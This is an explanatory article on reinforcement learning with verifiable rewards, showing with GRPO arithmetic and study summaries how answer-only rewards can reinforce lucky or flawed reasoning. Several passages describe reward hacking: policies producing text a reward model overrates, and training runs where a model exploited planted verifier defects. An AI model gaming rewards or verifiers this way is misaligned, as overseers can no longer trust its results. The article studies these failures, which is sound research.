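# How outcome noise in reinforcement learning rewards lucky but flawed reasoning

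## Training a model on right answers alone

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on questions with known answers. The model attempts each question, a program compares its final answer with the known one, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the attempts that got the answer right. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an open training recipe. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes RLVR as the basis of most open reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer.

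The reward depends only on the final answer, so a model can earn it by luck or despite a bad step that happened to do no harm. Training then reinforces whatever the model wrote on the way to that answer. It is harder to tell how much this matters, because lucky methods also fail often, and those failures count against them.

### One round of training

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a grade-school problem about a man who goes out three times a day and changes his face mask two times every time he goes out. How many masks does he use every two days? The answer in the key is 12.

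The training software gives the model this question several times. The model picks each token with some randomness, so the attempts differ. Each complete attempt, called a rollout, contains a chain of thought, which is the reasoning the model writes out in ordinary language, and a final answer. Researchers call the model in this role the policy because it determines which token comes next. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI on its reasoning models, describes the best-known case. The company's engineers sampled 16 rollouts per question, used 32 questions at a time, and limited each rollout to 32,768 tokens, later raising the limit to 65,536.

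Then the verifier grades each rollout. For mathematics, it can be a simple program. The DeepSeek team told the model to put its final answer in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a rule could find it and compare it with the reference answer. A match received a reward of 1 and anything else received 0. For programming problems, the verifier runs the code against test cases. The team left mathematical proofs out of the training set because it is hard to determine automatically whether a proof is correct, but included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, which are trivial to check. The model also received a reward for putting its reasoning between prescribed markers. The team deliberately did not grade the reasoning itself, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could find for itself.

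Finally, the software updates the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine which token it is likely to write next, so that rollouts with high rewards become a little more probable and rollouts with low rewards a little less. The next round starts with new questions and a slightly different policy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version that learned its reasoning by reinforcement learning alone, trained for 10,400 rounds. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

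So answer-only training works, in the sense that it produces far more right answers. Any worry about luck has to live alongside that result.

### The advantage, and an example with eight rollouts

Training also requires a choice about how much to change the probability of each rollout. A raw reward of 1 means little by itself, because nearly every rollout earns it on an easy question and few do on a hard one.

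An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), deals with this by training a second model, usually about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper approach, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the second model and compares each rollout with the others on the same question. If a group has $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean $m$, divided by the group's standard deviation $s$:

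$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

A positive advantage pushes the rollout's probability up and a negative one pushes it down. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, write the update in a simplified form that makes the role of $A_i$ easy to see:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$$

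Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid q)$ is the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, generates rollout $y_i$ in response to question $q$. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that rollout more likely, and the advantage multiplies it. The full algorithm also limits how far one update can move the probabilities and penalizes drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

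The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and $A_i$ multiplies every term, so every token receives the same advantage. This holds whether the token belongs to the sentence that solved the problem or to a false start or arithmetic slip that didn't affect the answer. *VeriGate* (2026) and *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) both treat this uniform credit as a basic limitation of the method, and many later papers try to assign credit more finely.

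Now take a group of eight in which one rollout is right. The mean reward is 1/8, or 0.125. The standard deviation is the square root of 1/8 × 7/8, about 0.331. The right rollout gets (1 − 0.125) / 0.331, which is about +2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones gets −0.125 / 0.331, about −0.38. If four of the eight are right, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and each right rollout gets exactly +1. The same arithmetic gives the other cases:

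| Right rollouts out of 8 | Advantage of each right rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

The only correct rollout on a hard question gets the largest upward push possible in a group of this size. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, each correct rollout gets a push of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. With 16 rollouts, as in DeepSeek-R1, one success among fifteen failures would get +3.87, leaving aside the format reward.

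If the model reached that success through sound reasoning, the large update is useful because it reinforces something the model rarely finds. But the formula doesn't account for how the rollout reached its answer, so a lucky guess also gets +2.65. Lucky guesses probably make up a larger share of the right answers on hard questions, because the model produces so few sound solutions to them. Wen and colleagues derive the same square-root expression for rollouts with correct reasoning, in an idealized case where sound reasoning always yields the right answer and unsound reasoning never does. A lone success must be sound under those assumptions, but without them $p$ measures only the share of right answers.

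When all eight rollouts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. It can start learning from that question only once a rollout succeeds, however the model reached the right answer.

Some of this depends on the variant. Gupta and Joshi list several, including Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by the standard deviation. The lone success in eight then gets +0.875, compared with +0.5 for each right rollout when half are right, so it still gets the biggest push, but by a smaller margin. Dr. GRPO also drops the original algorithm's division by rollout length, which concentrates a short rollout's push on fewer tokens. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups in which all rewards are equal. None of these variants changes what the verifier checks.

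### Outcome rewards and process rewards

An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is judged right, while a process reward depends on the quality of the reasoning steps. In the face-mask problem, an outcome reward is based on whether the rollout ends in 12. A process reward would take into account whether the model was right to calculate six masks a day from three outings with two changes each, and whether it was right to double that number.

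Process rewards are fairly easy to add to GRPO, but reliable step scores are hard to get. *DeepSeekMath* included a version in which a second model scores every step, and each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its step onward. Training can then make some tokens in a rollout more likely and others less likely.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026) compares two rewards for training a very small model, with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. The outcome reward checked the final number. The process reward was the share of the model's steps whose intermediate results matched those in a reference solution. Process reward alone brought test accuracy to 63.73%, and outcome reward alone to 53.75%. But on a sample of 45 questions, only 22% of reasoning traces counted as logically well-formed under process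 reward, compared with 40% under outcome reward. The process-trained model wrote long chains of reasoning that often contradicted themselves. The sample and model are too small to settle much, but the result is a reason for caution, because matching intermediate numbers is itself a proxy for good reasoning, and a model can do it while reasoning badly.

### How answer checking won out, 2022 to 2025

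Researchers compared the two kinds of reward before the term RLVR existed. Those early results are now dated because the models were far weaker and the training methods differed from GRPO.

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind ran the first thorough comparison of outcome-based and process-based training on a language task, again with GSM8K. In their most outcome-based setup, the model generated many solutions and was trained on those with the right final answer. The process-based model was trained to imitate full solutions written by people. The two models had similar final-answer error rates, 23.5% and 22.3%, but the outcome-trained model made more reasoning errors. Among problems with right final answers, human raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of its solutions, compared with 11.4% of the process-trained model's. Those figures are noisy. The outcome-trained model's rate is 7.9%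 if both raters had to find an error and 31.7% if one was enough.

The researchers also trained a separate reward model to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. Its predictions at each step agreed better with human judgments of the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. Training the policy against this reward model, instead of directly against the answer key, cut the rate of flawed reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%. The researchers guessed that recognizing a good step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. They cautioned that this might be specific to mathematics, where bad steps seldom lead to right answers.

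Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder competition problems and many more labels in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. OpenAI paid people to judge 800,000 individual steps. A reward model trained on those labels picked a correct solution from many samples on 78.2% of a set of test problems, clearly beating a reward model trained on final answers. The team chose not to train the model that wrote the solutions with reinforcement learning, so the study gives evidence about selecting among finished solutions, but not about what either signal would do to a policy under training. They did note that grading by final answer marks a solution as correct when its reasoning is wrong but its answer is right. In a smaller experiment, their outcome-trained reward models improved when a strong process model, instead of the answer checker, labeled solutions as correct or incorrect.

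Despite that evidence for process rewards, the field moved toward outcome rewards, and *DeepSeek-R1* gives reasons for doing so. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether it is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. A learned reward model also invites reward hacking, in which the policy finds text that the reward model overrates and produces more of it. Retraining the reward model to keep up takes more computing power and complicates the rest of the training process. For reasoning tasks, the team therefore used only rule-based rewards, with no learned outcome or process reward model.

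Checking an answer against a key takes almost no resources by comparison and needs no human labels. It also seemed hard to game, though Gupta and Joshi call this an assumption, and their survey collects many cases where verifiers failed. Even so, in October 2026 Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues still described GRPO and its variants as the mainstream approach to training reasoning models, because of their simplicity and robustness, in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*.

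### Same answer, same reward

A more accurate verifier would not remove the concern about luck. Qian and colleagues point out that even a perfect verifier gives dubious rewards when the model guesses correctly from an inconclusive chain of thought, because the verifier checks only the answer.

A flawed positive is a rollout whose final answer is right although its reasoning contains an invalid step. One of the outcome-trained models that Uesato and colleagues studied produced one on the face-mask problem. It correctly worked out six masks a day, but then wrote that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and answered 12. The researchers picked this rollout because it was bad, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

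A group of eight rollouts might contain this flawed solution, four sound ones that also end in 12, and three that end in something else. The five right answers each get a reward of 1. The group's mean reward is 0.625 and its standard deviation is about 0.484, so all five receive an advantage of +0.77 on every token, including the flawed solution's tokens about two days in a day. No term in the update depends on whether the reasoning is sound, because the outcome reward for a given question depends only on the final answer.

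## Right answers from wrong reasoning

The harm in rewarding a flawed solution like the face-mask one depends on the flaw. Most of what training reinforces is worth reinforcing if the model solved the problem properly apart from a mistake in a side remark, but almost none of it is if the model guessed the answer.

The term "flawed positive" covers both cases. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines it as a response that reaches the right answer but contains at least one invalid step, even if the answer doesn't depend on that step.

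### Two tests and four cases

Two tests help sort these rollouts. The re-run test keeps the reasoning up to and including the doubtful step, has the model rewrite the rest several times, and counts how often it still gets the right answer. Some training methods use the same kind of continuation to assign credit to steps. The altered-question test changes the numbers or conditions in the question and checks whether the same method still works.

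| Case | Re-run on the same question | Same method on an altered question |
|---|---|---|
| Lucky guess | Usually fails | Usually fails |
| Shortcut | Usually succeeds | Succeeds while the cue or habit still fits |
| Recalled answer | Usually succeeds | Fails, because the answer belongs to the old question |
| Harmless slip | Usually succeeds | Usually succeeds |

Suppose a model narrows a question down to four possible answers and picks one at random. If it picks the right one, it was lucky, because it would be wrong about three times in four if it picked again.

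*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a solution that shows how a shortcut differs from a lucky mistake. The task is to find the largest possible root of the polynomial $x^5 - 10x^3 + ax^2 + bx + c$, given that all five roots are real. The model assumed that the other four roots were equal and got the right answer, 4, but never showed that unequal roots couldn't give a larger one. The assumption would still work if the 10 were changed to 40, because the maximum in this family of questions occurs when the other four roots are equal. It would fail on a question that required five different roots.

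*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of recall. A physics question asks for the shape of a hanging elastic rope whose natural length is zero, which is meant to be derived from the law of elasticity. One model got stuck on the derivation and wrote down a parabola from memory, adding "I've seen this." It would probably give the same answer if run again, but that answer would be wrong for a rope with an ordinary natural length, which hangs in a different curve.

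Guo and colleagues also print a solution whose error looks harmless. An intelligence station has four passwords and picks each week's at random from the three it didn't use the week before. If it uses password A in week 1, what is the probability that it uses A in week 7? The model set up the correct recurrence and used it to get the right answer, 61/243. It then checked the result with a general formula, got a sign wrong twice, and arrived at 61/243 again. The annotators marked the whole solution as flawed, which is correct by the strict definition, although the model had reached the answer before it made the mistake.

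### Cases that are hard to sort

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples that are harder to classify. In one, a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. If the model continues from that step again, it will get 1/4 every time, so the rollout passes the re-run test. It fails the altered-question test, because the same method wrongly turns 26/63 into 2/3. The method worked only because of the fraction in the question, and re-running from the crossed-out sixes won't reveal that. Re-running from one step earlier might, if the model usually simplifies fractions correctly.

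In the other example, a model finds $x = -5$ when the correct value is 5, but the question asks only for $|x|$. Whether a slip like this is harmless depends on what the question asks. The sign error would do no harm with different numbers either, but it would make the answer wrong if the question asked for $x$ itself.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) describes a physics rollout that reached the right answer through a similar coincidence. The task was to count the values in a spectrum that lie below 14. The model wrongly argued that the non-zero values come in identical pairs, and counted zero plus one such pair. The two values are actually different, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was right. With a threshold of 11.8, the same reasoning would have given the wrong count.

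Some rollouts avoid the intended reasoning without taking any invalid step. Ren and colleagues describe a question that gives a 32-digit number and asks for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, tested nearby numbers to see which were prime, and multiplied runs of six until one matched. They count this as a shortcut because it bypasses the number theory the question was meant to test. But a number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves the answer, and the same search would work on other products of this kind. The rollout therefore passes both tests and isn't a flawed positive. Whether training should reward it depends on the question's purpose.

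### Six types of flaw in a small model

Mang and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family on outcome rewards alone. They then collected four solutions to each of 170 competition-style mathematics questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro read the solutions and drafted a list of the ways flawed reasoning had led to right answers. Four PhD students with training in advanced mathematics also read the solutions. They decided whether each one was a flawed positive, and either assigned it a type from the draft or wrote "Other" and explained why. The team used those explanations to revise the list and dropped five problems, four because the annotators couldn't judge the solutions with confidence.

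The final taxonomy has six types:

| Type | Count | Example | Likely case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected preconditions | 34 | Divides by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero, and it isn't | Harmless slip or shortcut |
| Numerical coincidence | 22 | Crosses out the sixes in 16/64 | Wrong method that happens to fit this question |
| Inductive overgeneralization | 21 | Checks $n = 1, 2, 3$ and declares a rule for all $n$ | Shortcut |
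| Miracle steps | 21 | Writes the right value after confused working, with no derivation | Recalled answer or lucky guess |
| Unverified assumptions | 18 | Assumes a triangle is equilateral, which is in fact the case with the largest area | Shortcut |
| Outcome irrelevance | 15 | Finds −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | Harmless slip |

The last column is an inference from the examples, because the annotators read the rollouts but didn't re-run them. It suggests that guessing is a small part of the problem in this model. Habits such as checking a few cases and assuming symmetry are at least as common, and they are harder to train away because they often give the right answer.

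The types can also occur together. One question asked for every pair of functions $f$ and $g$ on the positive integers that satisfies a certain equation. The model tried two pairs that failed, then wrote down the correct pair, $f(n) = n$ and $g(n) = 1$, without saying how it found it, and checked it only for $n = 1$. Later it calculated $f(f(n))$ as $n^2$ instead of $n$, which didn't affect its answer. Mang and colleagues count a miracle step, an overgeneralization and an irrelevant error in that rollout.

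### Where miracle steps come from

Mang and colleagues describe a solution in which the model solves a wrong equation, gets $x = -827$, and gives the correct $x = 73$ on the next line. Such a miracle step looks the same whether the model remembered the answer or guessed it. Re-runs would produce 73 often if the model could already retrieve it, but rarely if it was a wild guess.

The team tested for this kind of access by asking the model for only the final answer, with no written reasoning. They collected the model's top 64 candidates with beam search, which keeps the most probable continuations at each point instead of sampling one. The right answer was among the 64 for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had produced a miracle step, compared with 63% for the other types of flaw.

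Mang and colleagues think memorization from pretraining is a likely contributor, and they argue for it mostly by elimination. The problems aren't simple, since the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition-level ones on a single attempt even with written reasoning. Blind guessing can't explain the results either, because answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 different random guesses would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. They also doubt that the model estimates answers from cues in the question, because the candidate answers cover wide ranges that differ by question, and the success rate is about as high on OlympiadBench, whose answers include formulas, intervals and functions.

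The argument against estimation is the weakest, because the candidate lists in the paper look a lot like educated guesses. One AIME question is about a triangle whose circumscribed circle has radius 13, and the answer is 468. Of the 13 candidates the paper prints for it, 12 are multiples of 13. Another question asks how many starting positions, out of 2024, let the second player win a game. The answer is 809, about two fifths of 2024. The candidates include 1012, 675, 506 and 404, which are close to a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth of 2024. A model could produce these lists by combining numbers from the question in plausible ways, without having seen the answer.

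So the probe supports a narrower claim, that the model can often produce the right answer before it reasons at all, which is enough to make a miracle step possible. The gap between 83% and 63% is consistent with memorization, but it would also appear if miracle steps tended to happen on questions whose answers are easy to estimate, and the taxonomy contains only 21 miracle steps. Mang and colleagues describe the link as correlational. Changing the numbers in the questions would help distinguish memorization from estimation, because memorized answers would stay the same while estimates would change.

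### How often it happens

Ding and colleagues examined three models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, before any further reinforcement learning. Using another language model as the judge, they found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the rollouts with right answers. These flawed rollouts were most common on questions that the model seldom answered correctly. GRPO reinforces right answers most strongly on those questions.

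Human labels point to a similar range, which varies strongly with difficulty. Mang and colleagues had annotators check 859 right answers from two versions of their small model, one trained on outcome rewards and one trained with rubrics, which are scoring guides for the reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 14% of the right answers on MATH, the easiest of the four benchmarks, 41% on the AIME, 45% on the AMC (another American competition), and 53% on OlympiadBench.

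The highest figures come from Guo and colleagues, who built a dataset called MathOlympiadEval and had mathematics graduate students check the solutions in three rounds of review. Two models trained on outcome rewards, DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, gave right answers to 117 of 146 questions. Only 49.6% of those right answers had sound reasoning. On questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad the models got 13 right, none of them soundly. (The paper's introduction says that 57.7% of solutions to questions from one source, OpenMathReasoning, were flawed, but in its results 57.7% is the share of right answers with *sound* reasoning.)

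These annotators applied something close to the standard for a written proof, counting any logical gap or unjustified conclusion as a flaw. Many of the flawed solutions find the right maximum but don't prove that it is the maximum. Omitting that proof would lose marks at an Olympiad, but it's a different flaw from reaching the answer by luck.

Mang and colleagues also tested four leading models of 2025 on 32 questions. GPT-5 gave 29 right answers, 4 of them through flawed reasoning. The counts were 8 of 27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 for OpenAI's o4-mini. These rates would probably be lower on an ordinary set of questions, because the team chose questions that its own small model had answered correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. Flawed reasoning can lead to the right answer on such questions. On one geometry question, for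 instance, all four models overlooked the different orders in which four points could lie on a line.

The sample is also small, with one response per model to each question. From sampling error alone, GPT-5's true rate on such questions could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. o4-mini's solutions were so brief that the annotators sometimes struggled to tell whether a step was wrong or just missing.

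Measurements from 2026 suggest that lucky right answers are now rare on at least some hard questions. Yeadon and colleagues gave GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult question set. They left out multiple-choice questions to make guessing harder. Of 154 right answers, 24 (about 16%) contained an error. In 8 of these, the error came up during exploration or was repaired later. In 7 it was in a supplementary claim, and in another 7 it was a numerical or algebraic slip that didn't change the conclusion. Only 2 of the 154 answers relied on a failed argument, and one of those was the answer to the spectrum question. The other question asked whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when a mute is fitted. The model answered "down" based on an argument about the amplitude, which was the wrong quantity, but the frequency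 also goes down.

Shortcuts remain much more common. Ren and colleagues tested eleven models on competition and research-level questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and used a panel of language models to judge the solutions. The panel found a shortcut behind 8.2% of the right answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, 21.0% of those from GPT-5.5 and 23.7% of those from Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-4.1, an older model included as a weak reference, had the highest share at 44.1%. Difficulty mattered here as well. The panel flagged 2.2% of all solutions to textbook problems, right or wrong, and 37.4% of all solutions to questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

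These shares aren't comparable with the 16% from Yeadon and colleagues, because a shortcut isn't the same as an invalid step. Ren and colleagues showed this by running an ordinary step checker over 226 solutions with right answers. It flagged errors in 53% of the solutions that took no shortcut and found nothing wrong in about 15% of those that did.

### How judges mislabel reasoning

Nearly all these rates depend on a human or machine judge, whose mistakes can shift a rate by a factor of two. Weak language models tend to flag too many solutions as flawed. Ding and colleagues tested a range of judges on solutions that had right answers and already-labeled steps. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, caught 97.9% of the flawed solutions, but only 69.4% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. Weak models often objected to trivial matters like unsimplified fractions. The larger Qwen3-32B, which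 produced the estimate of 20% to 40%, caught 90.8% of the flawed solutions, and 85.1% of its flags were correct.

Stronger judges can also be too severe. Mang and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with their annotators on the same 859 solutions with right answers. Gemini flagged 388 as flawed, and the annotators agreed about 295 of them, or 76%. On MATH they agreed about only 44 of 94, so Gemini alone would have put the flawed share there at 30%, about double the annotators' 14%. It passed only 9 of the 304 solutions that the annotators considered flawed. Mang and colleagues reported a precision of 98.1% and took it to mean that Gemini wrongly flagged very few solutions, but that figure is the share of the solutions Gemini passed that the annotators also considered sound.

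The panel in Ren and colleagues caught 61% of the shortcuts that experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 17% of clean solutions. The team treats its rates as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms among the solutions the experts labeled, about a third of which took shortcuts. Where shortcuts are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged solutions, so a low rate such as Gemini's 8.2% may not be a lower bound.

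Experts also disagree about which reasoning is flawed. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists label most of the solutions in their study and, separately, had two language models debate all of them. The two procedures agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79.3% of the time. When both identified a faulty step, it was the same step only about half the time. The lead author had to settle 16 of the 24 cases of flawed reasoning behind a right answer. Some disagreement comes from different rules about what counts as an error. Mang and colleagues told Gemini to ignore mistakes that a model corrects as it goes, whereas Yeadon and colleagues counted a false claim even if the model later corrected it. Mang and colleagues' rule would have removed up to 8 of the 24 cases.

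Yeadon and colleagues found no sign that giving a judge the correct answer helps it catch flawed positives, which are solutions with a correct final answer but an error in the reasoning. They tested eight language models as judges, with and without the reference answer. Seeing the reference raised the share of errors caught by 30 percentage points when the final answer was wrong. For flawed positives, the share fell by 8 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

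They then left the wrong-answer solutions unchanged but told seven of the judges that each solution's wrong answer was correct. The share of solutions the judges flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they saw the true answer. In more than half the cases where a judge had previously identified the exact faulty step, it now passed the solution. The judges were relying heavily on whether the answer matched, which it always does in a flawed positive.

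## Does luck average out over many attempts?

Over many rollouts, the penalties for wrong guesses may outweigh the rewards for lucky ones, so that training discourages guessing overall. In June 2025, Wen and colleagues released a theorem that formalizes this idea. They published a revised version at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

### The theorem

Suppose we sort the model's rollouts on one question by whether their reasoning is sound or flawed. Let $p$ be the share with sound reasoning, whether or not their answers are right. A sound rollout ends in the right answer with probability $\alpha$, and a flawed one with probability $\beta$.

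The main assumption is that $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, meaning that correct reasoning produces right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. Wen and colleagues call this the Logic Prior because they believe pretraining gives a model enough knowledge and logic to make it true. They also assume that the group contains both right and wrong answers and is large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be close to their true values.

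The proof takes a few lines. With rewards of 1 and 0, sound rollouts earn $\alpha$ on average and flawed ones earn $\beta$. The mean reward over all rollouts is

$$m = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta$$

With a standard deviation of $s$, the average advantage is $(\alpha - m)/s$ for sound rollouts and $(\beta - m)/s$ for flawed ones. Substituting for $m$ gives

$$E[A \mid \text{sound}] = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{s}, \qquad E[A \mid \text{flawed}] = \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{s}$$

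If $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$, the first is positive and the second is negative. Wen and colleagues conclude that GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely in every round.

The algebra works for any division of the rollouts into two classes. In an earlier version of the paper, Wen and colleagues replaced correct and incorrect with "long" and "short", and used the result to explain why rollouts get longer during training. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) finds the same gap for a verifier that makes mistakes, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the shares of right and wrong answers it accepts. So only the assumption that sound rollouts succeed more often than unsound ones connects the theorem to reasoning.

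### A hundred rollouts

Suppose sound reasoning succeeds 90% of the time, flawed reasoning succeeds 25% of the time (like a blind guess among four options), and only a fifth of the rollouts are sound. A typical hundred rollouts would look like this:

| Reasoning | Rollouts | Right | Wrong | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20 | 18 | 2 | +1.07 |
| Flawed | 80 | 20 | 60 | −0.27 |

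The mean reward is 0.38 and the standard deviation is about 0.485, so each correct rollout gets +1.28 and each incorrect one gets −0.78. Of the 38 rewarded rollouts, 20 (about 53%) are flawed, and each gets the same +1.28 as a sound solution. But the 60 flawed rollouts that failed get a total of about −47, while the 20 that succeeded get a total of about +26.

Training can discourage flawed reasoning even while most of the rollouts it rewards contain it. If a survey of flawed positives finds that half of a model's right answers have bad reasoning, we still need to know how often the same kind of reasoning fails before we can tell whether training pushes the model toward it.

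### Small groups

Real groups often contain 8 or 16 rollouts, which is hardly the large number that the proof assumes. Fortunately, the result doesn't need it.

The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the total upward push on the right rollouts equals the total downward push on the wrong ones. In a group of $G$ rollouts with $k$ right answers, each total is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for any group size, the update is exactly the group's standard deviation times the difference between the average direction for the right rollouts and the average direction for the wrong ones.

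In the example, 47% of right rollouts are sound (18 of 38), but only 3% of wrong ones are (2 of 62). A group of eight with three right answers has a total push of about 3.87 in each direction. On average, sound reasoning receives 47% of the upward push and 3% of the downward push, for a net of +1.71, and flawed reasoning receives a net of −1.71. A different number of right answers changes the size of these figures but not their signs, unless all eight answers are right or all are wrong, in which case the group contributes nothing. Averaged over all groups of eight, a sound rollout gets +0.98 and a flawed one gets −0.25, both slightly smaller in size than in the large-group calculation.

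The bias that Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* does not contradict this, because it changes the size of an update but not its direction. It arises in groups with mixed results. If a model solves a question one time in twenty, a group of eight produces an update only when it contains at least one success, and then the group's mean is at least 1/8. Because that is higher than the model's true success rate of 1/20, a right answer looks less exceptional than it is and gets too little credit, whether it was lucky or sound. Yang and colleagues also note that the error averages to zero once groups whose answers are all right or all wrong are included.

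Small groups add noise. One group may contain a lucky guess and a sound solution that went wrong on the last line, and its update will favor the guess. Bay and Yearick calculate that a question with a 5% success rate needs groups of 69 to get 95% of the update that a very large group would give, while groups of eight get only about half. Rad and colleagues compare the noise to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies in small populations. Most of the noise should cancel over many groups, but a method that disappears from the model's rollouts can't earn more rewards.

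### Shortcuts that beat honest work

The assumption that $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$ is much easier to break. Suppose an honest method is long and error-prone and gives the right answer 40% of the time, while a shortcut gives it 60% of the time. If the model uses each method in half of its rollouts, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean and standard deviation of the reward are both 0.5. The normalized advantage then averages −0.2 for the honest method and +0.2 for the shortcut. Larger groups and longer training don't help, because the shortcut earns more reward on average.

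Wen and colleagues could reply that this misreads $\alpha$, but the shortcut still earns a higher average reward under their definition. They count reasoning as correct only if its logic is accurate and leads to the right answer, so an honest attempt with an arithmetic slip is classed as flawed. In the same hundred rollouts, twenty honest attempts are free of errors and right, so $\alpha$ is 1. The other eighty are thirty failed honest attempts and fifty shortcuts, and thirty of the eighty are right, so $\beta$ is 0.375. The assumption now holds comfortably. The error-free solutions average +1 and the rest average −0.25, but the honest method as a whole still averages −0.2 against the shortcut's +0.2. The theorem is correct about error-free solutions, but a model starts using a method before it has made any mistakes. Training might also teach the model to make fewer slips, which would raise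 the honest method's success rate, but the theorem doesn't establish whether that would happen before the shortcut took over.

*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes GRPO runs in which this kind of takeover happened. The researchers planted defects in the training data or the verifier, and trained until the model's reward exceeded that of a model trained without the defects. The model exploited the defects and lost its reasoning ability. Because the researchers planted the defects and chose when to stop training, the experiment shows what happens when a shortcut earns more reward, but not how often ordinary training sets contain one.

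A shortcut may need more than a slight advantage before a model adopts it, though. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained very small models on arithmetic problems with one written intermediate step. They corrupted some of the questions and some of the intermediate steps, but kept the final answers correct. A model could calculate the answer from the intermediate step or directly from the question. When few of the steps were corrupted, the models used the step they had written. Above a threshold, they ignored it and worked from the question.

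At low noise, that threshold was higher than the corruption rate of the questions, so the models kept using the written step even when it was the less reliable source. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a preference for simpler rules, since finishing from the written step takes one operation instead of two. Their models learned by predicting the next token, without reinforcement learning, so the result is only an analogy for RLVR.

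Wen and colleagues accept that the Logic Prior can fail. A base model may have picked up biases or false beliefs that happen to produce right answers, and training would then reinforce them. They suspect this is why DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote hard-to-read reasoning that mixed languages.

### Flawed reasoning can become more reliable

The theorem also treats $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as fixed, but training changes both. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, the expected GRPO update points in the direction that most quickly raises $m$, the model's chance of a right answer. $m$ rises if the model reasons soundly more often, but also if its flawed reasoning becomes more likely to reach the right answer.

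In the example with a hundred rollouts, increasing the share with sound reasoning by one percentage point raises the success rate by 0.65 points. Increasing $\beta$ by one point raises it by 0.8 points, because 80% of the rollouts have flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues expect $\beta$ to fall as training removes spurious associations, but nothing in the reward favors a lower $\beta$.

In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026), outcome rewards raised a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on a set of hard logic problems from 46.0% to 91.31%, but the model's reasoning often still contained invalid steps. If, for instance, half of the trained model's rollouts were sound, the flawed half would need to reach the correct answer at least 83% of the time to produce that accuracy. The gap between $\alpha$ and $\beta$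 would then be at most 17 points, so outcome rewards would only weakly favor sound reasoning.

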